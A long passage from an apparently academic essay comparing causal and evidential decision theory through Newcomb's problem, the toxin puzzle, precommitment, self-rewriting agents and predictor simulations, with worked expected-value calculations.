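Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a loss that is harder for a causalist to explain away. Three boxes, A, B and C, are arranged in a circle. A predictor who is 80% reliable put nothing in the box she expected the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one after that. The agent picks a box and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. Suppose it picks A. If it expects to keep A, B looks $70 better because B probably contains the $100. If it expects to swap, B looks $70 better because A probably contains the bill. A causalist therefore pays the $60 either way. On average it breaks even on the boxes and so loses $60, although it could have had the same box for free by picking it at the start.

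Gallow defends CDT and accepts this result. He admits that the causalist can't blame a lack of opportunity, since someone who never swapped would do better with the same money in the same boxes. He calls the loss a tragedy of the commons, in which the agent's earlier and later selves each choose rationally but end up worse off because they can't coordinate. Schwarz doubts this, because such tragedies need parties who want different things, and both selves want only the largest total. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. With a perfect predictor, the first box a causalist picks always contains the bill, while the first box an evidentialist picks is always empty, so the game favours evidentialists. But one of the three boxes always contains $100, another contains a bill for $100 and the third is empty, and every player may pick any of them. The causalist therefore has a weaker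 excuse than the one Lewis gave for two-boxers, who had no million available to take.

### Evidentialists who pay

Evidentialists also pay to avoid their own later choices. Gallow imagines an evidentialist choosing between two boxes on behalf of an orphan, Oliver. Box M always contains $10 more than box L, but a 90% reliable predictor has put an extra $100 in both boxes if it predicted she would choose L. V is 90 for L and 20 for M. Oliver can see into the boxes and offers to tell her what is there. She knows she would then take M, whatever he said. If keeping him quiet costs $60, she pays, because 90 − 60 is more than 20. Whatever the boxes contain, Oliver ends up with $70 less than if she had let him speak.

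Evidentialists who do this take home $30 for their orphans on average, while people who listen and take M take home $20. It looks as foolish as paying to cancel Tuesday's sale, but the evidentialists seem to lose money only if we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, as a causalist would. A causalist who buys a box from the seller loses money by anyone's accounts, since after many sales the seller has his money.

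Weatherson meant his signalling game to show that evidentialists can also do worse in this plainer sense. Evidentialists average 42 in it, while followers of Gallow's theory average 127. The theories differ only about what to announce when the coin lands tails. If the demon has predicted that the player would say Up, it guesses at random after either announcement. If it has predicted Down, it takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails. The player's expected payoffs after tails are as follows.

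| | Demon predicted Up | Demon predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Say Up | 34 | 40 |
| Say Down | 22 | 44 |

An evidentialist who trusts the demon compares 34 with 44 and chooses Down. Gallow's theory in effect adds up each row, and 74 is more than 66, so its followers choose Up. Other causalists disagree with Gallow. Arntzenius prefers the better equilibrium, Down, so his followers also average 42. On Joyce's view, the answer may depend on which way the player was leaning at the start. So some causalists make the same choice as evidentialists in this game. The game also shows that an evidentialist can't treat lower average winnings as proof that a theory is false, since EDT would fail the same test.

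Weatherson also uses Ahmed's defence of EDT against him. Ahmed had objected that the two kinds of player in Wells's game have different evidence, because each knows how it will choose later. Weatherson replies that two-boxers and one-boxers also have different opinions about what is in the opaque box, so the objection would undermine the riches argument for one-boxing too. It would also undermine the comparison in the opt-out case, because on Monday the causalist expects to buy a box the next day and the evidentialist doesn't. An evidentialist who accepts Ahmed's objection therefore can't use the 20 cents as an argument against CDT.

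The sure loss on Monday therefore seems less damaging than it first looks. It comes from a choice on which the two theories agree, given what the buyer expects to do later, and it needs an agent that can foresee its own choice and can't change it. The single offer on Tuesday is a stronger objection. Weatherson complained that long-run winnings can depend on payoffs that are irrelevant to the choice in dispute, such as the 400 in his game, but the Adversarial Offer has only one choice, and the buyer's losses come entirely from it. Lewis's reply that the agent is poor because he was given nothing to win doesn't work here either, since one of the boxes probably did contain $3 and the buyer could have kept his dollar in any case.

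A causalist can still say that buying was the better bet given what was already in the boxes, and that an evidentialist who declines has probably passed up a $2 profit. Both claims are true if the predictions are usually right. But a causalist who relies on them must be willing to keep buying as long as the seller has boxes to sell, knowing each time that he will think the box overpriced as soon as he has paid for it.

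## Does the verdict change if the agent chooses its decision procedure rather than its act?

A causalist who keeps buying the seller's boxes would be better off if he were someone who turned them down. Under CDT, he should commit to turning them down if he can still influence her prediction. On Saturday, the day before she makes it, committing to buy nothing is worth 0 to him and committing to buy a box is worth −0.25. By Monday, the procedure he adopts can no longer affect her prediction, so he would rather commit to buying a box.

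### Binding before and after the prediction

Much more money depends on the timing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that binding itself to take one box would raise the chance that the agent finds the million by some amount Δ. The agent also gives up the $1,000 in the transparent box, so

U(bind to one box) − U(remain a two-boxer) = 1,000,000 × Δ − 1,000

With a 99% accurate predictor, Δ, the increase in the probability of the million caused by binding oneself to one-box, is 0.98 if the agent does so before the prediction and zero if it does so afterwards. Binding itself beforehand gives the agent an expected $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. Binding is worthwhile whenever Δ exceeds 0.001, so an agent that follows causal decision theory should bind itself before the prediction even if the predictor has only a slight chance of noticing.

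Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe a contract that commits an agent to taking one box. It costs $300,000 and requires the agent to pay another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. After signing, even a causalist will take one box, because doing so is $1,000 better whether or not the million is there. With the 99% predictor, signing before the prediction is worth $690,000 to a causalist, compared with $11,000 for not signing. An evidentialist won't pay $300,000 for the contract, because it will take one box anyway. After the prediction, the causalist won't sign either.

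Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent expects the same thing to happen next whether it evaluates its next act or its whole plan, so evaluating the whole plan does not by itself let a causalist avoid the fee. A causalist treats its future acts as interventions, which carry no evidence about the past. An evidentialist can treat them as such evidence, so EDT splits into two theories, depending on whether the agent considers its next act or its whole plan. A plan can help a causalist with the predictor only if the predictor can detect that the agent has adopted it, for example by signing a contract.

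Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends a policy of two-boxing no matter how early in life the agent chooses its policy.

### What would a self-rewriting causalist become?

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an agent that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite its own decision procedure. It would adopt a procedure that always picks what the agent would have wanted at the moment of rewriting, judged by the effects the procedure could have from then on. This procedure would not one-box in every case. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday, it would still two-box against a predictor who examined it on Sunday, however likely it thinks it is that the predictor left the million, because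 the rewrite cannot affect what the predictor left.

| When the predictor examined the agent | Value on Monday of one-boxing | Value on Monday of two-boxing | What the rewritten agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | Takes both boxes |
| Tuesday | 990,000 | 11,000 | Takes one box |

Soares and Fallenstein describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a causalist's choice of procedure oddly depends on when it chooses, even though its preferences stay the same. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. An agent may rewrite itself, then someone copies it, then the agent and its copy each get another chance to rewrite themselves, and finally they play each other. At the first opportunity, a causalist makes itself a cooperator, because the copy will then cooperate too. If it missed that opportunity, it refuses the second one,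 because rewriting itself would no longer change its copy.

Their retro blackmail case shows that this can be expensive. A researcher who has read an agent's original code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. After she obtains the code, but before she decides, the agent can make itself unable to pay. If it were the kind of agent that would do so, she could work that out from the code and would not release the virus. But a causalist agent reasons that her prediction depends on code it can no longer affect, and that if she is going to release the virus, being able to pay will save it $50 million. If it were certain that she would release the virus, it would even pay $49 million to avoid losing the ability to pay her.

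Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causalist agent can't be relied on to repair its own decision theory. A causalist could reply that the agent is making the best of a forecast it can't change. This reply defends the agent's choice, but it also gives whoever writes the agent's original code a good causal reason to write it differently.

### Does a good disposition make its acts rational?

Causalists usually answer that it is rational to become a one-boxer but irrational to take one box. David Gauthier rejected a similar separation between disposition and act in the case of promises. People who always do what is best for themselves will break a promise whenever they gain by it. Gauthier thought that others can too easily recognise such people, and will exclude them from agreements that would have benefited everyone. He therefore thought it better to be a constrained maximiser, who keeps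 mutually beneficial agreements and otherwise pursues their own interests. He argued that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the agent would gain by breaking the promise. By the same reasoning, an agent who was right to become a one-boxer is also right to take one box.

McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, connects Gauthier's conclusion with resolute choice, in which an agent carries out a plan because it adopted the plan, even if another act now looks better. The usual alternative is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what its later self will do and plans around it, as the buyer does when he pays 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale. Resolute choice would save the causalist $60 in Gallow's three-box game, because the causalist could plan from the start to take a box and keep it. But it wouldn't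 help the buyer if he makes his plan on Monday, because the best plan by causal standards is still to buy a box. He keeps his dollar only if he is carrying out a plan he made before the prediction.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One keeps a bomb and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set it off. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for the second to refuse and die, because it was reasonable for him to become a threat-ignorer.

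Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made its life go better. Parfit responds by adding to the example that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago. Acquiring it did make his life go better, so the revised view still implies that he should withhold the coconut. To avoid this, Gauthier could say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is making one's life go better. But trustworthiness mostly helps people when they are negotiating agreements, not when they have to keep them, so this version no longer supports keeping every promise.

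The three versions also differ about Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent made itself a one-boxer before the prediction and now faces the boxes. The first two versions support taking one box, because it was reasonable to acquire the disposition and doing so has probably made the agent a millionaire. But the disposition can bring no further benefit, and keeping it during the choice will cost the agent $1,000. On the third version, as under CDT, the agent should therefore take both boxes if it can.

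Parfit takes a second example from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, and Gauthier's view implies that burning the manuscripts is rational too.

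A one-boxer can fairly object that burning the manuscripts does nothing to keep the man safe, whereas a predictor rewards an agent because it will take one box. The coconut case is harder to dismiss. Being disposed to ignore threats protects the man only because he really would ignore them, yet refusing the coconut still seems irrational. The case is closest to a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes in which the agent sees that one box is empty and takes only that one. In the original problem, the agent doesn't yet know whether its disposition has worked, so the comparison doesn't settle what it should do.

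There is also a problem with inferring which acts are rational from which procedures CDT recommends. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the point that Gauthier can't defend his theory by saying that the ordinary self-interest theory tells people to adopt it. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's rival theory is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, its advice about what to believe doesn't matter. Similarly, if a causalist would rewrite itself as a one-boxer, that shows that being a causalist has disadvantages, but not that CDT is wrong about which acts are rational. Lewis could therefore accept everything said about the value of one-boxing dispositions and still hold that the predictor rewards irrational choices.

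### Can an agent adopt an intention for its benefits?

So far the agent has had a contract, a drug or access to its own code. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) asks whether someone could manage without such aids. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You don't have to drink anything to keep it.

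If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, then intending to drink and doing so is worth $990,000, and having no such intention is worth $0. The best result would be to intend to drink, collect the money and then not drink. But someone who plans to change their mind in the morning doesn't intend to drink. The billionaire's contract forbids hypnosis and external incentives that could secure the intention, such as arranging for a hitman to kill you, or for your assets to go to a political party you dislike, if you refuse the toxin.

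Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. On this view, you can't form the intention to drink the toxin just to win the million dollars, because the prize gives you a reason to intend to drink it but no reason to drink it. He says reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that ordinary rational agents couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

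EDT doesn't make it any easier. By the afternoon you know whether the money has arrived, so drinking would give you no new evidence about it. Kavka's character tries to reason like a one-boxer by looking for evidence that earlier recipients of the offer won the money if and only if they drank, but he learns that he is the first person to get it.

Gauthier and McClennen both hold that a rational person can form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. For Gauthier, the rational act in the afternoon is the best one compatible with the commitment made the night before. *On the Rationalist* (2009) calls an answer of this kind the Rationalist Solution, and says it must show that the earlier intention gives you a reason to drink that outweighs all your reasons not to. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises the link that Gauthier and McClennen make between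 rationally forming an intention and rationally carrying it out.

Their answer faces a dilemma. If you can still revoke the commitment in the afternoon, you seem to have no reason to keep it, since the money is already yours. If you can't revoke it, you will drink the toxin, but it is hard to call that a choice. Being bound in this way is fine for someone who only wants the money, and a causalist can achieve it by signing a contract or rewriting its code. But a causalist that has only its own resolve, and knows how it will reason in front of the boxes, may be unable to become a one-boxer even though becoming one is worth 990,000.

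### Spohn's reflexive decision theory

Wolfgang Spohn thinks a causalist can drink the toxin and take one box without such aids. He had been a two-boxer since 1976, and used to accept the standard reply that predictors reward irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), he says this reply had come to sound self-pitying to him, and calls it "poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality".

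An ordinary causal model of a decision contains the agent's possible acts and their effects, but not the decision that produces the act. Spohn's reflexive models add a variable for the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention. The agent can then ask what else its decision situation causes. The diagrams show two possible answers for Newcomb's problem, with causes drawn below their effects.

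```
   Eells's model            Spohn's model

      money                    money
      /    \                   /    \
prediction  act          prediction  act
     |       |                 \    /
     |    decision            decision
      \     /
   earlier feature
```

The model on the left underlies Eells's metatickle defence, which recommends taking both boxes. In the model on the right, the decision influences the prediction. If an agent can make the predictor leave a million by deciding to take one box, it has an ordinary causal reason to decide that way.

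Spohn uses the smoking gene example to explain the difference. If the gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone with the desire may as well smoke. If instead the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person who could control the desire wouldn't have it and wouldn't smoke. Spohn offers the first verdict as proof that he isn't an evidentialist, since an evidentialist might abstain in both cases.

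Spohn then has to convert the reflexive model back into an ordinary one that compares acts. Removing the decision from the diagram leaves its two effects, the act and the prediction, correlated with no visible cause. The usual method would represent this correlation with an arrow from the earlier event, the prediction, to the later one, the act. CDT then deletes every arrow that leads into an act, so the connection would disappear. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came first. The arrow represents their common origin in the decision, not a causal influence of the act on the prediction. He argues that it shouldn't matter whether the decision's other effects occur before or after the act. With this arrow and a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is again worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000.

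A standard causalist will probably object to this step. If the agent decided on one box but its hand slipped and it took both, the million would still be there. The arrow therefore correctly represents the effect of changing the decision, but not of changing the act alone. Spohn can reply that a rational agent controls its act only by deciding, so the decision is the right thing to evaluate. The argument then depends on whether the decision comes before the prediction.

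In the toxin puzzle, the billionaire asks for an early decision. Spohn holds that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who is decided before midnight will drink the toxin the next day without further thought. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent may not hear about the boxes until it is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this by deliberating, just as people have always believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question. He concedes that this may be a weak point in his account, but says it is the only weak point.

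Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion, even after the predictor has filled the boxes. If the agent reconsiders, its act comes from a second decision that didn't influence the prediction, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

A predictor who is right 99% of the time must also foresee most reconsideration, so the agent's state before the prediction must largely determine its later thinking. That helps Spohn only if the earlier state was already a decision. If it was just a trait that would later shape a decision, the model on the left is correct. The polar bear example doesn't show that it was a decision, because a person can be disposed to reach a conclusion without having reached it. Neal's objection therefore seems right for an agent that hasn't yet made up its mind, but it has less force against one that settled the question years ago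 and doesn't reopen it.

### Intervening on the act or on the rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a way to state the disagreement exactly. A mechanised causal graph pairs each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable that determines how it behaves. The mechanism for an act is the agent's decision rule, which in Newcomb's problem influences both the act and how the predictor makes the forecast.

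If the agent evaluates an outside intervention on its act, the act no longer carries information about its decision rule, and the prediction does not change. If it evaluates an intervention on the rule, both the act and the prediction change. In the two calculations below, p is the agent's credence that the million is in the box.

| What the agent imagines setting | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
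| Its act | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |
| Its decision rule | 990,000 | 11,000 |

Researchers could estimate each row with an experiment. For the first, they would randomly assign acts to many similar agents in a way that the predictor couldn't foresee, and the agents assigned to take both boxes would average $1,000 more. For the second, they would randomly assign decision rules before the predictor examined anyone, and the one-boxers would average $979,000 more. Both results would be facts about causes, so a causalist and a one-boxer could agree on them.

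*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) suggests that CDT goes wrong because it leaves the agent's decision function out of its causal map. This diagnosis is incomplete because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, an agent that follows CDT will still take both boxes even if its map includes its decision rule, since it intervenes on the act. To one-box, the agent has to intervene somewhere else on the map.

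When the agent can see what is in the boxes, choosing a rule isn't enough to make it take only one. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor leaves the million only if it predicts that the agent will take one box on seeing it there. Causalists and evidentialists both take the extra thousand when they see the million, and average about $11,000. Either would commit beforehand, if it could, to leaving the thousand whenever the million is there, which would raise its average to $990,010. To follow that rule without having committed to it, an agent must evaluate the rule without using what it now sees. MacDermott and colleagues call this updateless CDT, and it takes one box in both versions of the problem.

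Updateless CDT still defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact twin, because physically altering one twin's decision rule would not change the other's. Functional decision theory recommends cooperation because it treats the two rules as one function that both twins run.

The graphs don't determine which intervention a rational agent should consider. An agent facing boxes that are already full or empty may still be able to change the rule it is about to follow, but it can't change the rule the predictor examined. If the graphs had separate variables for the earlier and later rules, only the earlier one would influence the prediction, and setting the later one would give the same result as setting the act. Updateless CDT therefore requires the agent to act as though it were choosing earlier. A causalist will ask why the agent should do so. It would once have wanted to, but that is the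 same consideration that failed to persuade Parfit.

### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory does better than another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes measuring a theory by the average utility that would result if someone imposed it on a whole population, for example through education. This measure is itself causal, since it compares what would happen under different interventions.

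In his model of Newcomb's problem, an agent's decision theory determines its act and may also influence the prediction. Let Δ now be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidentialists to take one box, CDT does better only when

Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

This is the same threshold as for an agent deciding whether to bind itself, because imposing a theory on people binds them.

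Whether Δ is above the threshold depends on how the predictor works. Suppose half the population follows each theory, and the predictor is correct for 99% of each group. It might rely on people's age and schooling, which happen to correlate with their decision theories but wouldn't change if they learned a different theory. Or it might examine their brain activity, which would change. The table gives the average winnings after everyone has learned the same theory.

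| What the predictor relies on | Everyone follows CDT | Everyone follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Age and schooling | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| Brain activity | $11,000 | $990,000 |

In the first row, the predictor keeps forecasting one-boxing for half the population, whatever people now do. Its accuracy falls to 50%, and causalists collect an extra $1,000 each. In the second row, the predictor adapts and remains 99% accurate. Two predictors with identical records can give opposite results, so an agent that knows only the record can't tell which theory would do better.

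The first row is slightly unfair to EDT. Sjölander assumes that evidentialists have correct beliefs about the correlation between acts and winnings in the original population, but that correlation no longer holds after the teaching. An evidentialist who knew that everyone had learned the theory regardless of background would see that its act was no longer evidence about the prediction, and would take both boxes.

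Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, which tells agents to maximise their own utility instead of the average effect of an act across the population. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the rest, a causalist who considers only the average effect will smoke, while a follower of personal decision theory will smoke only if they are among the 60%. He proves that this theory does at least as well as any other by his measure if agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their utility only through their acts. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem when the predictor responds to the agent's theory. Personal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes and does as badly as CDT.

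A causalist can accept this measure as a guide to what to teach. A causalist education minister who expected predictors to scan her pupils' brains should teach the pupils EDT, since this would cause the predictors to leave them more money. If a predictor had already scanned her own brain and filled the boxes, she could take both boxes without contradicting herself.

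## What if the agent might be the predictor's simulation?

The education minister can safely take both boxes only if she knows that her choice comes after the prediction. A predictor that has scanned her brain might run a copy of her, show it two simulated boxes and watch what it chooses. The copy would also believe that it was the minister, and its choice would determine whether the predictor put the million in the real box. If she can't tell whether she is the copy, she can't be sure that it is too late to affect what the real box contains.

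Lewis described replicas of this kind in 1979 but did not ask whether the agent might be one, which Neal finds strange. That possibility would give even CDT a reason to recommend taking only one box.

### Why a very good predictor might need a copy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him is that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he notes that people could base their choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. To foresee such a choice reliably, a predictor would need to know almost everything about the person. Aaronson therefore calls the prediction problem "you-complete" and concludes that the predictor must have a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of the person.

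Neal argues for the same conclusion by asking how a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time. Some people's choices will depend on whether they recall a particular memory, or whether their pencil breaks halfway through a calculation. Data about other people won't reveal this, so the predictor has to simulate the agent's thoughts and the room they are sitting in. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. On that view, a detailed enough simulation is conscious, and it can't tell from its thoughts that it isn't the original.

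Perfect copies of people are probably impossible, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone to duplicate a physical state without disturbing it. Neal thinks close copies may be possible in principle, although some would choose differently from their originals. A computer program would be much easier to copy, but he sets that case aside, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

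### One simulation

Suppose the predictor runs a single simulation, and the agent assigns a credence of one half each to being the original and being the simulation. The table shows how much the original gains if the agent takes one box instead of two.

| | The other one takes one box | The other one takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is the original | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Agent is the simulation | +1,000,000 | +1,000,000 |

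Neither act is dominant, because taking both boxes is better in the first row and taking one is better in the second. The agent has to weigh the rows by its credences:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, however accurate the simulation is. The credences don't have to be equal, because taking one box has the higher causal expected utility whenever the agent's credence that it is the simulation is above 1/1,001.

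EDT also recommends taking one box, by a margin of 999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, this margin is about twice CDT's, because CDT counts only the effects of the agent's own choice, and the original and the simulation each make a separate choice.

The simulation wins nothing and presumably stops existing soon after it chooses, so the calculation works only if the simulation cares how much the original wins. If an agent would not care about this as the simulation, its choice matters to it only if it is the original. It should therefore choose as though it were the original, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes as usual.

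Neal thinks this indifference would be bizarre, because the simulation has almost exactly the original's thoughts and never knows that it isn't the original. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about anyone who closely resembled them, would have no reason to care about their own future self. The second argument is less convincing. People may care about their future because it will grow out of what they are experiencing now, and the original's future doesn't grow out of the simulation's experiences. But the simulation doesn't have to care very much. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, taking one box has the higher expected value as long as the simulation values the original's winnings at more than a thousandth of what the original does. A causalist who cared less than that would take both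 boxes in either position, and the original would get $1,000.

### Predicting from categories

A less accurate predictor doesn't need to simulate anyone. In the feasible scenarios that Neal describes, the predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as education, height or brain volume, and finds out how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, 80% of the population belongs to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that forecast the majority choice in each category would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It would be right about 77% of each group if it instead forecast one box for everybody in the second category and for a random 13.9% of the first.

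The predictor has to be somewhat dishonest to collect the data. It has to convince a sample of people that they face a predictor with a certain accuracy, and then watch what they do. If their choices are less predictable than claimed, it claims a lower accuracy to new people, and repeats this until the claim is true.

Neal also requires the agent's confidence in the predictor to hold given everything the agent knows about itself. He criticises a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so under EDT, too, she should take both. If people don't know which category they are in, their confidence in the predictor should match its overall accuracy,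 whichever act they choose. Private knowledge can change that confidence, for instance if someone thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing and doubts that the predictor allowed for it. Neal calculates that the effect is often small, and that it vanishes if the agent has no reason to think that its own categories differ from the others.

### One prediction for everybody

Neal thinks people should take both boxes against a predictor who uses categories. To persuade one-boxers, he starts from the smoking gene problem, where nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. He calls the gene a lesion. He then changes the story so that everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. People can no longer tell from their desires whether they have the lesion, so the metatickle defence doesn't apply. Neal thinks they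 should still smoke, since abstaining won't remove the lesion.

His next step is an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for a whole population. Suppose everybody knows that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box, but not which. The predictor does know, and puts a million in everyone's opaque box if one-boxers are the majority. An agent that starts with even credence in the two possibilities, and thinks of itself as typical, can treat its own choice as a sample of one:

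P(80% take one box | I take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

V is therefore 800,000 for taking one box and 201,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends taking one. But in this population either everyone finds $1 million or no one does, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. Neal concludes that the riches argument fails here.

EDT's expectation that one-boxers will average more fails only within a single population. If the predictor visited many towns, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%, four-fifths of all one-boxers would live in the rich towns. One-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal recognises a similar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperators may do better on average because they tend to come from cooperative groups. He replies that the players cannot control which group they belong to.

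Neal then considers ordinary predictions based on the categories people belong to. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants differ in religion, diet and reading. Any of these differences might help a predictor, but an agent choosing a box doesn't know which ones matter. Neal thinks that if the agent knew exactly how its upbringing was connected to the prediction, it would see that it should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, the agent should take both even without knowing the connection.

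Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. He says an agent faces a different problem once it knows the common cause, because its choice is then no longer evidence about the box. Neal's examples make two-boxing easier to accept, but this last step still relies on the principle that evidentialists reject.

Neal's stronger example is an election. A tolerant, conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks her voting would be a sign that other conscientious people will vote too. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home to avoid bad news about the result. Under CDT, she may also have reason to stay at home, but only because one vote is unlikely to make any difference. Neal finds the evidential reason bizarre, which seems right.

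### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor whose simulations sometimes go wrong might run three and follow the majority. Neal assumes that the original and all three simulations can randomise independently, and that each takes one box with the same probability p. The chance that at least two of the simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the original's expected winnings are

1,000,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − p)

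The original's expected winnings are highest when p is about 0.999833, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. They are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if all four always took one box. Occasionally taking both boxes rarely loses the million, because one simulation that does so can't change the majority. The gain is larger when the prizes are closer in size. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the best probability of taking both boxes would be about 1.7%, and the gain would be about $8.43.

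An agent in the middle of this problem reaches the same figure by causal reasoning. It has a 1/4 chance of being the original and a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and a simulation's choice matters only if the other two disagree. So

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = −1,000/4 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000

which is zero when p is 0.999833. If p were higher, the agent would prefer two boxes, and if it were slightly lower, the agent would prefer one, so the mixture is stable. Neal takes this to refute the idea that an agent and its simulations are really one person who must always choose alike.

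The formula also has a consequence that he doesn't discuss. If the agent is sure that the others will all take both boxes, its own choice can't change the majority, so it should take both too. Always two-boxing is therefore also self-supporting, although it leaves the original with only $1,000. CDT alone doesn't rule out this result, but an agent that adjusted its leanings gradually would reach it only if its initial inclination to take one box were below about 1/6,000.

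Neal also applies simulation to Newcomb Insurance, where a causalist who tries to choose a whole plan keeps changing its mind. Its final choice may depend on a passing distraction, so he argues that only a detailed simulation could predict it. If the predictor simulates the agent, CDT can settle on taking one box and betting on the predictor, which pays about $125. He suggests that the Adversarial Offer may be impossible without simulation for the same reason. That seems doubtful, because the seller may not need to predict very accurately. To make a profit, the seller must be right more than two-thirds of the time if the prize is $3, but only slightly more than half the time if it is just above $2, and the rock-paper-scissors program beat chance without simulating anyone.

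### Which credences lead to the best policy?

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this approach works in general. They look for a rule that assigns probabilities to the agent's being in each position, so that CDT permits the policy that would have been best in advance. They judge policies evidentially, by the expected payoff conditional on the agent's having the policy.

One of their examples is a predictor that tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and follows the simulation's choice, and on heads it fills the opaque box at random, which makes it right 75% of the time. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, first as the simulation and then as the real agent. This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, where someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't tell the wakings apart. "Halfers" keep a credence of 1/2 in tails and divide it equally between being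 the simulation and being the real agent, so their credence that they are the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" give each of the three possibilities a credence of 1/3.

Thirders and halfers both recommend taking one box at the usual stakes, but they can disagree when the prizes are closer. Suppose the prize in the opaque box is only $2,500. Judged in advance, one-boxing is worth $1,875 and two-boxing $1,625. When deciding by causal reasoning, a thirder values one-boxing at about $167 more than two-boxing, while a halfer values it at $125 less and so takes both boxes.

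The thirder's rule works because it gives each position a credence proportional to how often the agent can expect to occupy it. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that CDT with these credences always permits the best policy if everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and twins who respond less directly to the agent's policy. If the response is a suitable polynomial, the agent can model it as the result of a fixed number of simulations. If the response is only continuous, a series of such models can approximate it as closely as desired.

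They also give a rule that doesn't need explicit simulations, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that position s occurs, and let ρ(s) measure how strongly whatever occupies it responds to a small change in the agent's policy. Then

P(s) = ρ(s) × N(s) / Σ ρ(t) × N(t)

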